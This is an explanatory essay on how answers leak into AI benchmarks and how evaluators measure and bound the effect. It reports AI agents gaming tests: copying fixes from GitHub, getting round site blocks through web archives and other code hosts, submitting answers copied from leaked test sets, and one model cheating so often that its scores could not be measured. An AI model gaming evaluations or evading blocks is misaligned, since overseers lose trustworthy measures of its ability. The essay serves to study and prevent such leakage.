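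CAISI also reviewed one attempt per model at each of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In two tasks, o3 found a later version of the code and used it in a successful solution. Agents had internet access so that they could install the packages their tasks required, but o3 used it to fetch the project's current code from GitHub or to install the latest release and read the source. The two cases CAISI detected could have added at most 0.4 percentage points to o3's score. The Cybench counts can't be converted to rates this way because CAISI had run different models different numbers of times.

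All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes. It warns that its tool may have missed cases and that the counts are detections, not absolute claims about how any model behaves. The counts are therefore minimum figures for those models and weak evidence about newer ones. The models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. For example, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

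At Poolside, agents turned to the internet after the engineers cleaned the project history. They looked for the project on GitHub, and when Poolside blocked that site, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, which are servers that programmers download software from. Some of these attempts failed. But the same fix can be reached through either the project history or the web, so blocking only one of them still leaves the fix available.

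*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its own files, tools and automatic scoring. The company's audit found that agents in several environments could find the solution in the project history. In one environment, the solution was on another branch of the project in 519 of 2,698 tasks. In another, SWE-smith, the designers had introduced each bug without committing it, so a single Git command restored the working code. The team rebuilt the projects so that agents could reach nothing from after the starting commit.

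In 24 of 66 sessions checked in an environment called OpenSWE, the agents had fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The agents that went to GitHub may have had easier tasks, so the leak may not explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains most of it. In SWE-rebench V2, another coding environment, agents had fetched material over the network in 11 of the 19 sessions that earned full marks.

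The team couldn't disconnect every environment from the internet, because some had to download packages during set-up. Instead, they wrote rules for which sites, pages and types of request to allow. Even an approved package server can leak answers, as in the imaginary coding test. The public server for Go packages will supply any later commit of a project, and copies of the project under other owners' names contain the same versions. The team therefore had to block the task's own project and all its copies before allowing other downloads from the server.

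### Error messages and feedback from the scorer

Zarov and colleagues found that answers leaked most often through the environments' replies to the agents. In 60 environments, some form of the reference answer reached the agent, usually in feedback on its work, in extra data attached to a tool's output, or in an error message meant to help it try again. For example, whenever an agent failed a task in SWE-rebench V2, the reply listed every hidden test by name with its result.

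They found these leaks by reviewing between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days throughout training. They searched the records for warning signs, such as an agent opening the scorer's files or text in the feedback that looked like a reference answer. For the three best sessions in each environment, they also reconstructed the agents' work from the record of edits and checked what it actually did. Before acting on a finding, they confirmed it in the original logs.

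In total, the team made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments, but many of the fixes were unrelated to leaks. The team fixed faults that crashed sessions in 49 environments and broken tasks or incorrect scoring in 34. The figure of 60 also measures only exposure, because an agent may ignore a list of test names that it can see. And these environments were for training, which rewards agents for finding any leak that raises the score. But the audit covered several public sets of coding tasks, and evaluators who build tests in the same way can expect the same faults.

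The team fixed the feedback by reporting only whether the work was correct, the score and the number of tests passed. An agent that can submit repeatedly can still learn something from the score alone. The team also updated 48 environments to stop grading repeat submissions. They now generally keep reference answers on a server that the agents can't reach and bring in the hidden tests only for grading. They assume that an agent can read or change almost anything on the machine where it works, so hiding an answer in an obscure folder isn't enough.

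### Information from after the forecast date

In some tests, an AI system must predict events that have already happened. The evaluator chooses a past date, lets the system read only what was available then, and compares its forecast with the outcome. This gives results immediately, whereas testing forecasts of future events may take years. Evaluators usually enforce this limit on reading with a search engine's date filter.

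El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well search engines' date filters work. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they collected about 100 web pages, using Google's filter to exclude anything dated after the day the question opened. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. An AI model then rated how much each page revealed about later events. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer.

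Pages with early dates still contained later information. A database of missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its publisher kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 news article contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but discussed Finland joining NATO in 2023. A missing event can also reveal an answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that included no war.

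El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training data ended. They measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better.

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages with nothing from after the date | 0.242 |
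| Only pages with strong clues or the answer | 0.108 |

A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of 51% would score 0.24, and one who always gave it 67% would score 0.11. Without leaks, then, the model did barely better than answering 50% every time. The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had a page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all their questions would be smaller. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts. Its ratings matched those of human raters on 76% of a sample of pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

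They recommend searching a frozen copy of the web from before the date, although they didn't test this. Even if every page is old, the selection can hint at later events if a present-day search engine makes it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" among pages from before 2022. Articles about conflict in the Middle East appeared near the top, presumably because of the Hamas attack on Israel on that date in 2023. A search for "June 18" showed no such pattern.

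A frozen copy also doesn't stop a model from remembering the outcome from training. In a cricket-betting environment, the Avalon agents won 61.8% of their bets, when well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with memory of the matches, though it could also reflect skill. For a simulation of disaster insurance, they altered the historical storms so that a model couldn't recognise the season. The most secure remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, so that there is no answer to leak, just as there is none when the ganzfeld target is chosen after the receiver has answered. The evaluator then has to wait for the results.

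### The developer's own harness

On some public leaderboards, the companies that build agents run the test themselves and submit the results, so they control the harness, and the evaluator may not know what it contains. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, described three cases in which a company's software gave its agent the answers.

OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the program for its agent OB-1. The organisers removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded the folder of tests for each task during set-up. The company said this happened by accident because it had reused its internal testing code, and the organisers removed the results but invited the company to resubmit. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions. In several attempts it downloaded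 the solution from the internet and put it in that file, and the organisers set those scores to zero.

ForgeCode's was the only case in which the answer came from the internet during the test. The other two agents would still have had the answers if the evaluator had disconnected the network and cleaned every file in the task. A search for known answers would probably have missed OpenBlock's solutions too, because they were encrypted. The organisers now require a transcript of every successful attempt, have an AI model check it for shortcuts, and take down any submission whose developer has given the agent information about specific tasks. They also rely on other users to spot cheating. An evaluator with the resources to run every agent in a standard harness would have more control, but the agent itself could still contain stored answers.

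### What isolation costs

CAISI looked at what agents had used the internet for before deciding how much of it to block. They had mostly installed software packages. In cybersecurity tests, they had also consulted manuals and "cheat sheets" for programming languages and used FactorDB, an online database that helps with some code-breaking challenges. CAISI therefore left some access open in its cybersecurity tests when it took its coding tests offline. It plans to keep monitoring which sites agents try to reach, in case the restrictions block legitimate work.

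A test without internet access may understate what a system can do in real use, where it could look up an unfamiliar error or read another package's source code. CAISI accepts that some tasks require full internet access, and that allowing it may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's ability. When an agency is testing whether a model can break into computer systems, underestimating that ability could be more dangerous than overestimating it.

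Evaluators can't block internet access for some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to download a video of someone playing the computer game *Zork* and list the player's moves. In a transcript that Adams and colleagues cite, GPT-5.4 looked for the moves on a site that collects fast playthroughs. In another task, an agent building a graphics program found a similar published program and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues hesitate to call this cheating, because recognising that someone has already solved a similar problem is an important part of programming.

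Poolside also found that it couldn't cut off GitHub completely, because the software that sets up and scores the tasks needed it. Zarov and colleagues dealt with this by giving the environment wider network access during set-up, then closing all open connections and applying stricter rules before the agent's first command. This takes more work than disconnecting the machine, and it requires knowing in advance which sites the agent will have good reason to visit.

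The developer of the coding tool Cursor reserves its strictest conditions for tests built from old public projects. It reduces each project's commit history to a single commit and blocks all network access except to approved package registries. It prefers tests built from private code, such as its own CursorBench, because no public fix exists and the agent can use its tools as it would in normal use. However, outsiders can't easily check a private test for other faults.

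Evaluators also sometimes differ on whether to allow internet access for the same test. CAISI found during its review that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It learned this from the other evaluators' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't state a clear preference. CAISI now asks benchmark designers to specify which tools and access a model should have. An evaluator could run a test both ways and publish both scores, but the difference would reflect both the answers an agent could no longer copy and the manuals it could no longer read.

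## How can one tell whether an open channel raised the score?

Counting the answers a subject can reach doesn't show how much they raised its score. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, researchers gave 100 questions from MedQA, a test built from medical licensing exams, to Gemini Deep Research, a Google agent that searches the web and summarises what it finds. For 60 of the questions, the agent visited a page that contained both the question and its answer. The agent scored 99% with web search on and 97% with it off. The underlying model could already answer nearly all the questions, so web search, including the 60 leaks, added about two points.

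To measure a leak's effect, the evaluator has to estimate what the score would have been with the channel closed. One way is to close the channel and run the test again, much as Pfungst did when he hid the answer from the questioner. Another is to close every channel except the suspected one. A third is to compare the subject's scores on questions whose answers it came across with its scores on the rest.

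### Closing the channel and running the test again

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied three search agents from Perplexity, which lets its customers block particular websites. They gave the agents SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. They logged every page the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets.

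The agents retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, and for 1% to 4% of the questions in the other tests. The official copies of HLE and GPQA on Hugging Face require permission to view, but other users had uploaded open ones, some without the canary string. In one log, an agent calculated an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE, and submitted the copied answer. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset pages.

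The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and had the Perplexity agents answer the exposed questions again. Their accuracy fell by about 15%. The agents and questions were the same in both runs, so the drop can't be due to the exposed questions being easy.

To find the effect on the overall score, the evaluator multiplies the fall in accuracy by the share of questions exposed. If the 15% is in percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the agents' HLE scores. Han and colleagues note that a one-point change can alter HLE rankings, so an effect this size could matter in a close comparison.

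*Glasseek* makes the same comparison for five agents on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require a lot of web searching. The researchers counted a run as leaked only if a scan for suspicious links and queries flagged it and an AI judge found that the retrieved text closely matched the question. They then blocked sites known to host the test, filtered out searches that mentioned it by name, and stopped the agents from opening local answer files.

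| Agent | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, before and after blocking | Overall score, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

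Agents-A1 lost 45 points on the exposed questions, which lowered its overall score by five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 26 points on its exposed questions, but it had so few that its overall score fell by only half a point. With the leaks blocked, the agents still answered between 47% and 76% of these questions correctly, so an evaluator who had marked every exposed answer wrong would have deducted far too much.

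The smallest difference in the table may be luck. Apodex-mini had about 42 exposed questions, and its accuracy on them fell by the equivalent of two answers. An agent that takes the same test twice often gets a few different questions right each time, even if nobody has blocked anything.

Blocking the leaks doesn't change the order of the five agents, but it puts Agents-A1 below Glasseeker-9B, the researchers' own agent, which scored 61.6% with the same safeguards. The researchers had an interest in this result, but they released their filter so others can repeat the comparison.

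Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records two different kinds of correction to the model's BrowseComp scores. One correction was to the score from a set-up where a lead agent delegated the searching to other agents. An improved detector flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model answered eight correctly again. The score fell by three answers, from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%.

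The other score came from a single agent. The detector flagged three of its answers, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The group of agents also lost three correct answers, but Anthropic measured that loss by rerunning questions. For the single agent, Anthropic in effect assumed that all three answers would have been wrong without the leaks. If the single agent had answered correctly on a rerun as often as the group did, it would have lost about one answer instead of three.

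Even the rerun may have overstated the effect, because all 11 answers were correct the first time and a second attempt could only lower the score, even with the leaks still open. To allow for this, an evaluator could also rerun a sample of correct answers that the detector hadn't flagged. If a quarter of those also came out wrong, ordinary variation could account for most of the three losses.

Blocking a site can also remove legitimate help, such as manuals. The evaluator can check for this by applying the same block to questions that had no leak. If accuracy falls on those questions too, the block is removing more than leaked answers.

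The same answers may also be available elsewhere. Han and colleagues also ran the tests with a filter that excluded pages dated after each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, especially for Perplexity's Deep Research agent on HLE. Some of the excluded pages may have been copies or discussions of the test on other sites, but others may have been useful new material. The 15% figure covers only leakage through Hugging Face, so the total effect of leaked answers could be larger.

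### Leaving only one channel open

An evaluator can't block a trained model's memory and rerun the test, so tests for training contamination usually remove every other source of information instead. If the subject still answers correctly, the remaining channel is enough to produce those answers. David Marks used this design when he matched remote-viewing transcripts to their sites from the stray cues alone.

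In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to a test of 120 old bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. An agent reads a failure report and has to find the code that caused the failure. The reports and fixes are public, and each bug has an identifier such as ZooKeeper-2845, so a model might remember the bug from its training data.

To test what GPT-5.4 could do from memory, the researchers took away the code, the project history, the internet and all tools. They gave the model 66 reports, leaving out another 54 that named a faulty file or function because it could have copied the name. The table shows the average share of the faulty files and functions the model identified.

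| What GPT-5.4 received | Faulty files | Faulty functions |
|---|---|---|
| The report and access to the code | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| The report with the bug's identifier | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| The report without the identifier | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Only the project's name and the identifier | 0% | 0% |

The identifier gave GPT-5.4 no advantage. With the identifier, the model named slightly more files and slightly fewer functions, but both differences are small enough to be noise. Given only the identifier, it found nothing. In a separate experiment, the model failed in all 360 attempts to work out the identifier from the report. It had evidently not learned to look up these fixes by number.

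The 21.1% of functions that the model found from the report alone are harder to interpret. The model may have remembered some of the fixes. It could also have guessed which function was at fault from its knowledge of how the project is organised, since a report may mention a component such as "LocalHealthMonitor". The experiment measures the combined effect of memory and guessing but does not separate them.

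The 21.1% is also not an upper limit on the help that memory gives in the full test, because a model may recognise the right function when it sees the code, even if it couldn't have named it beforehand. Jiang and colleagues conclude that exploring the code matters a great deal, but accept that they can't rule out some contribution from training.

The same design gave a very different result on BrowseComp. *Glasseek* reports that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions with no access to the web or local files, while a group of smaller open models averaged 1.5%. The researchers attribute GPT-5.5's result to the growing breadth of models' knowledge, though it could include answers memorised from the test. Either way, a model could think of a likely answer first and search only to confirm it, which is much easier than the open-ended research that BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

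GPT-5.5 might lose fewer than 28 points if it had no such knowledge, because it would probably find some of the same answers by searching. Testing a channel alone can overstate its importance if the subject has other ways to reach the same answers, or understate it if the channel's information is useful only in combination with something else, like the half-remembered function.

Han and colleagues also tested Hugging Face this way, by letting the agents search only that site. An agent limited to one site has more reason to dig through it than an agent with the whole web available, but on HLE and SimpleQA these agents still scored well below what they achieved with ordinary web pages from before the tests' release.

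### Comparing exposed and unexposed questions

Both designs require new runs. An evaluator who has only the transcripts of a finished test can instead group the questions by exposure and compare the subject's accuracy across the groups. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* does this for Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible, on 6,803 questions from six medical tests.

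The researchers sorted exposure into the three grades described earlier and used a different method to detect each:

- **Links that reveal the test.** A program checked the addresses in the search results for the names of tests, sites that host datasets, and sites that publish exam questions.
- **The question or its context, without the answer.** The program measured the longest stretch of text that a retrieved page shared with the question.
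- **The question with its answer.** An AI judge decided whether the page contained the exact question next to the correct answer. It had to reject similar questions with, for example, a different patient's age or test results.

On a sample of questions that people had also checked, the AI judge detected 83% of the leaked answers, with no false positives. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams and has been online since 2022. It found the answers to less than 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a test from 2025.

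The table shows the agent's final accuracy on three of the tests, grouped by the most serious exposure for each question. The number of questions is in brackets.

| Most serious exposure | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% (872) | 90% (533) | 38% (1,456) |
| Links only | 88% (351) | 84% (934) | 44% (971) |
| Question or context, no answer | 69% (16) | 62% (115) | No cases |
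| Question and answer | 97% (34) | 95% (507) | 74% (23) |

The agent did best when it had found the answer. But on MedQA and MedMCQA, it did worse on questions where it had seen only links to the test than on questions with no exposure, and much worse where it had found the question without the answer. Reading a question a second time on a website is unlikely to make an agent so much worse at answering it.

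A more likely explanation is that these questions were harder. An agent searches more when it struggles to find an answer, and each search is another chance to run into pages about the test, so harder questions are more likely to be exposed. The researchers assume that the groups are equally difficult, but the table gives good reason to doubt it.

Comparing an agent's accuracy on exposed and unexposed questions can hide most of a leak's effect if the exposed questions are harder. Suppose a test has 800 easy questions, of which an agent can answer 90% unaided, and 200 hard ones, of which it can answer 40%. The agent finds the answers to 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and gets 90% of both kinds right. Its accuracy is 90% on the 50 exposed questions and about 82% on the other 950. An evaluator would conclude from that eight-point gap that the leak had added about four correct answers. But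 it added 20, because without it the agent would have got 16 of the 40 hard questions right instead of 36.

If the pages had contained only the test's name, the agent would have got 25 of the 50 exposed questions right. The evaluator would then see 50% against 82%, and might think the pages had confused the agent even though they had no effect.

Han and colleagues detected a leak's effect on GPQA scores only when they reran the test with Hugging Face blocked. In the first run, the agents did no better on the questions for which the agents had found a copy of the test than on the rest. With Hugging Face blocked, the Deep Research agent did worse on those same questions.

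In four sets of runs on the distributed-systems test, the instructions included the bug's identifier, and agents searched the project files for it in 34 of 1,440 attempts. None of them found a fix, and Jiang and colleagues report that these attempts scored lower than the others. Here too, the agents that looked for a shortcut may have been the ones that were struggling.

The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of the leak. Exam websites may copy popular questions more often, and textbooks may cover those questions better. The exposed group would then be easier even without the leak.

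One way to avoid these differences is to follow the agent through a single question. The researchers who tested Tongyi Deep Research compared its provisional answers on the turn when a leaked answer appeared and the turn after. Accuracy rose from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA and from 8% to 90% on MedQA. Accuracy would have risen further, but some websites list the options in a different order, so the agent sometimes chose the wrong letter at first and corrected itself a turn or two later.

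These jumps are strong evidence that the agent used the answers, but they greatly overstate the effect on its score. The researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent hadn't yet answered, so the low starting figures partly reflect unfinished work. The same agent scored 89% on MedQA with web search off, so it would probably have got many of the exposed questions right without the leak. It found answers to 34 MedQA questions and got 33 of them right. At its overall accuracy of 91%, it would have got about 31 right, so the leak may have added only two correct answers across 1,273 questions, or somewhat more if the exposed questions were hard.

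The researchers also calculated hazard ratios, which medical researchers use to compare how quickly patients recover or die. Among the runs that reach the tenth turn without a correct answer, for example, some agents have already seen a leaked answer and the rest haven't. The hazard ratio compares how often the two groups reach a correct answer on that turn, and averages this comparison over all the turns. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups do so equally often, and a ratio of 2 means that agents that have seen the leak do so twice as often.

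The ratio for leaked answers ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the six tests. The highest figure is very uncertain because it rests on five turns in which an answer appeared, with a confidence interval of 2.5 to 32. The MedMCQA figure, 2.3, is much more precise. The ratio for links that only revealed the test was below 1 on five of the six tests. It was 0.45 on the medical questions of MMLU, another widely used test, so agents that had encountered such links reached a correct answer less than half as often as those that hadn't. Comparing runs at the same turn partly controls for question difficulty, since the agent has already finished many of the easy questions by then, but the remaining questions can still differ in difficulty.

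The paper's headline figure, that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, appears to come from 149 HLE questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those without any exposure. But it found the answers to only three questions, which could have added two points at most. The rest of the gap comes from questions where it had seen only links or context. It got 21 of the 72 exposed questions right and 16 of the 77 others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

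An agent with a low exposure rate on one test may also have a high rate on another. The researchers found no leaked answers when Valyu Deep Research took the first 100 MedQA questions, perhaps because Valyu searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, instead of the general web. They then tried it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the papers in PubMed. The study's main text gives a leakage rate of 78%, while its appendix gives 65 questions out of 100. On either figure, the agent was well protected from leaks only when a test's material lay outside the sources it searched. The researchers have no score for Valyu with its search turned off, so the effect of the exposure on its score is unknown.

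### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

To score attempts in which a subject cheated, an evaluator must assume something about how the subject would have done honestly. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon therefore ranged from 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures to more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

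Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures. This assumes that the model would have failed all of them without cheating, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but in this case it meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks.

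If METR caught all the cheating, the two extreme assumptions give lower and upper limits for what the model would have scored without cheating. If METR missed some, the data still count some cheating as success, and even the lower limit of 11.3 hours may be too high.

Anthropic's choice between rerunning answers and marking them wrong could change Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score by less than a percentage point, because it affected only 11 of 1,266 questions. By contrast, METR's estimates for tasks that take a person 16 hours or longer can depend on a handful of attempts, because only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take that long, according to the news site The Decoder.

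The scoring also determines how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The Decoder reports that METR doesn't believe Sol is far above the current state of the art, which makes the highest figure implausible. Closing the loopholes and repeating the flagged attempts would show how many Sol can pass without them. The estimate would still have a wide margin of error because there are only five very long tasks.

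## How far could a channel of known size raise a score?

An evaluator who can't close a channel and rerun the test may still be able to calculate the most the channel could have raised the score. If a subject with no ability can receive only a few bits about the answers, its average score has a ceiling, however it uses them. Information theorists derived this ceiling for data compression, and the same mathematics applies to a leaked answer key.

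### Bits, mutual information and capacity

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers identify one of four equally likely options, and identifying one of k such options takes log₂(k) bits. If a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the evaluator picks each correct option at random, the answer key contains 200 bits.

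Entropy measures uncertainty about a value as the average number of bits needed to send it with the best possible code. The mutual information between the key and a leaked message is how much the message reduces the key's entropy. If an invigilator lets slip that the answer to question 1 is either A or B, the subject's uncertainty about the key falls from 200 bits to 199, so the mutual information is one bit. The mutual information is lower if the subject might have misheard.

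A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it could carry. If an invigilator can either cough or stay silent on each question of a 100-question test, the channel has a capacity of 100 bits, even if he never coughs. Evaluators usually have to work with capacity because they don't know how much of it was used.

### The fewest bits for a given score

Let D be the share of questions the subject gets wrong. Imagine someone who sees the subject's answer to one question and wants to work out the correct one. They first need to know whether the subject's answer is wrong. Their uncertainty about this is the binary entropy,

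h(D) = −D log₂(D) − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

If the answer is wrong, which happens in a fraction D of cases, they also need to know which of the other k − 1 options is right, and this takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. They began with log₂(k) bits of uncertainty, so the subject's answer must have supplied at least

log₂(k) − h(D) − D log₂(k − 1)

bits per question. A subject with no ability can only have got this information through a channel.

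The formula comes from the theory of lossy compression, which deals with how few bits can store something if the copy may contain errors. *Rate Distortion Theory*, by Cover and Thomas, defines one standard measure of error as the probability that a copied symbol is wrong. Here, that is the probability of a wrong answer. *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (2011) gives the formula for any number of equally likely symbols.

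For four options and a score of 50%, h(D) is 1 and D log₂(3) is about 0.79, so the minimum is 2 − 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits per question. The subject therefore needs at least 21 bits to raise its average on the 100-question test from 25 to 50. The table compares this minimum with the number of bits needed when the channel leaks complete answers, at two bits each, and the subject guesses the rest.

| Average score out of 100 | Fewest bits that could produce it | Bits if complete answers leak |
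|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 13 |
| 40 | 7.8 | 40 |
| 50 | 21 | 67 |
| 75 | 79 | 133 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 |

An evaluator should therefore state a channel's limit in bits rather than answers. A channel that can carry four complete answers can carry eight bits, and by the formula eight bits could raise a guesser's average from 25 to just over 40. An evaluator who counted only the four answers would put the maximum average at 28.

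The formula also assumes a random answer key. If the test's author made C the correct option half the time, a subject who always picks C would score 50 without receiving any message during the test.

### Why accidental leaks usually do less

To get close to the limit, the sender and the subject need to agree on a code beforehand, such as a numbered book of 256 random answer sheets. The sender, who knows the key, finds the sheet that best matches it and sends that sheet's number, which takes eight bits. The best of 256 random sheets scores about 38 marks on average.

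With 21 bits, the book could hold about two million sheets, and the subject would average about 48. To average 50, they would need 24 bits. The average falls slightly short because the formula describes what the best codes achieve on extremely long messages, as *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) explains. *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* gives the main correction for n questions as half of log₂(n) bits, which is 3.3 bits here.

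An accidental leak isn't encoded to raise the score as much as possible. A forgotten answer sheet reveals two bits for each question it covers, but most of those bits would raise the score more if they were spread over the whole test. Hints can also use bits inefficiently. If the subject learns whether each answer is in the first or second half of the options, it receives 100 bits but still averages only 50 correct answers.

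But some careless remarks can raise a score a lot for the little information they reveal. An invigilator who mentions that C is the most common answer gives away two bits, and a subject who then picks C throughout will average about 30. Revealing the answer to one question also takes two bits but adds only three-quarters of a mark.

The formula is less reassuring for small effects. In the Princeton ganzfeld experiments, receivers picked the sender's target from four options 32% of the time. A channel would need to carry only about 0.018 bits per session to produce this, or about six bits over all 329 sessions. A leak that revealed the target outright in one session in ten would carry about ten times as much. The minimum would be enough if the leak made the receiver slightly more likely to choose the target in every session.

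To rule out a leak through the sender's wall on capacity alone, the experimenters would have had to show that the wall let through less than a fiftieth of a bit per session, which is probably beyond any practical test of soundproofing. If receivers had scored 75%, a leak would have needed to carry at least 0.79 bits per session to explain the score, and ordinary measurements might have ruled that out. The lower figure isn't evidence that anything leaked.

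### Limits on a single lucky score

The limits so far apply to averages, but an evaluator often has to explain a single score. A blind guesser scores 50 or more on the 100-question test about once in 15 million attempts. Suppose the channel carries ten bits, so it can deliver one of 1,024 messages. Each message would lead the subject to hand in some answer sheet, and each sheet had a 1 in 15 million chance of scoring 50 or more. The chance that at least one of them would score that high is therefore at most 1,024 in 15 million, or about 1 in 15,000, so a ten-bit leak is a poor explanation for a score of 50, even when combined with luck.

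*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general rule for people who analyse the same data repeatedly. If what an analyst has learned about the data fits into b bits, the probability of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be on fresh data. For a score of 50, the rule stops being useful at about 24 bits, the same point at which the book of answer sheets begins to average 50.

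The rule holds only if the message never exceeds b bits, even if it averages b bits or fewer. A fault that exposes the entire key in one test out of 200 and nothing in the others leaks one bit per test on average, but the subject can score 100 whenever it happens. Dwork and colleagues give a formula for how likely a high score can be when only the average is limited. With one bit of mutual information, the chance of scoring 50 could be as high as about 2%, compared with 2 in 15 million if the message never exceeds one bit.

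### Guessing one secret

In some tests, the subject needs the whole of a single secret, such as the flag in a hacking challenge. The evaluator then wants to know how much a leak raises the chance of guessing the secret in one try. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows that mutual information can be a bad guide to that increase.

One of his examples compares two programs that handle a random 64-bit secret number. The first prints the number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. It leaks about 8.2 bits on average, but one time in eight it reveals the whole number. The second always prints the number's last nine bits. It leaks more on average, but someone who sees its output has only a 1 in 36 quadrillion chance of guessing the rest.

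Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. Let V be the probability that someone who makes the best possible guess gets the secret right in one try. The secret's min-entropy is log₂(1/V), and the min-entropy leakage is the amount by which a message reduces it:

log₂(V after the message ÷ V before it).

A min-entropy leakage of b bits multiplies the chance of guessing the secret by 2ᵇ. This leakage is about 61 bits for the program that prints the entire number one time in eight, and nine bits for the program that prints nine bits.

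When every secret is equally likely and the program's output depends only on the secret, the leakage is log₂ of the number of different outputs the program can produce. Smith proves that this also equals the channel's capacity. An evaluator can therefore calculate the leakage by counting the possible outputs, without knowing how often each one appears.

Smith acknowledges that one number can't describe every threat. A program that always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret has almost the same min-entropy leakage as the one that reveals everything one time in eight. If the subject has eight guesses, it will always find the secret from the program that hides three bits. But if a wrong guess ends the test, the program that sometimes reveals everything could be more dangerous, because a subject that recognises a full disclosure can wait for one before guessing.

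### A simpler bound that covers more tests

The rate formula assumes equally likely options and a subject who knows nothing. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a limit with fewer assumptions. They were studying statisticians who look through their data before deciding which result to report. In one of their examples, a researcher measures 2,000 genes and reports the one most strongly correlated with weight loss. The correlation will probably be weaker in a new sample, because her choice of gene depended partly on random variation in the first sample.

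To apply this to a leak, treat every possible answer sheet as a result the subject could report. A sheet chosen without knowledge of the key has some expected score. If a leak influences the choice of sheet, the subject can favour one that happens to match this key. For an average over n independent questions, each marked between 0 and 1, Russo and Zou's bound becomes

expected gain ≤ √(I / 2n),

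where I is the mutual information between the key and the subject's choice of sheet. It is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits, so an evaluator multiplies a number of bits by 0.693 to convert it.

In the 100-question example, 20.8 bits are 14.4 nats, and the bound is the square root of 14.4/200, or 0.268. The rate formula gives a largest gain of 0.25 from that many bits, so the simpler bound is only slightly too high. Because the bound is an upper limit on what a leak could add, an evaluator who subtracts it from a score makes the most pessimistic correction.

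The limit on the gain grows with the square root of the information, so the first few bits can raise it the most. Four times as much information at most doubles the limit. A longer test lowers it. The same 20.8 bits could add no more than 8.5 percentage points to the score on a test of 1,000 questions.

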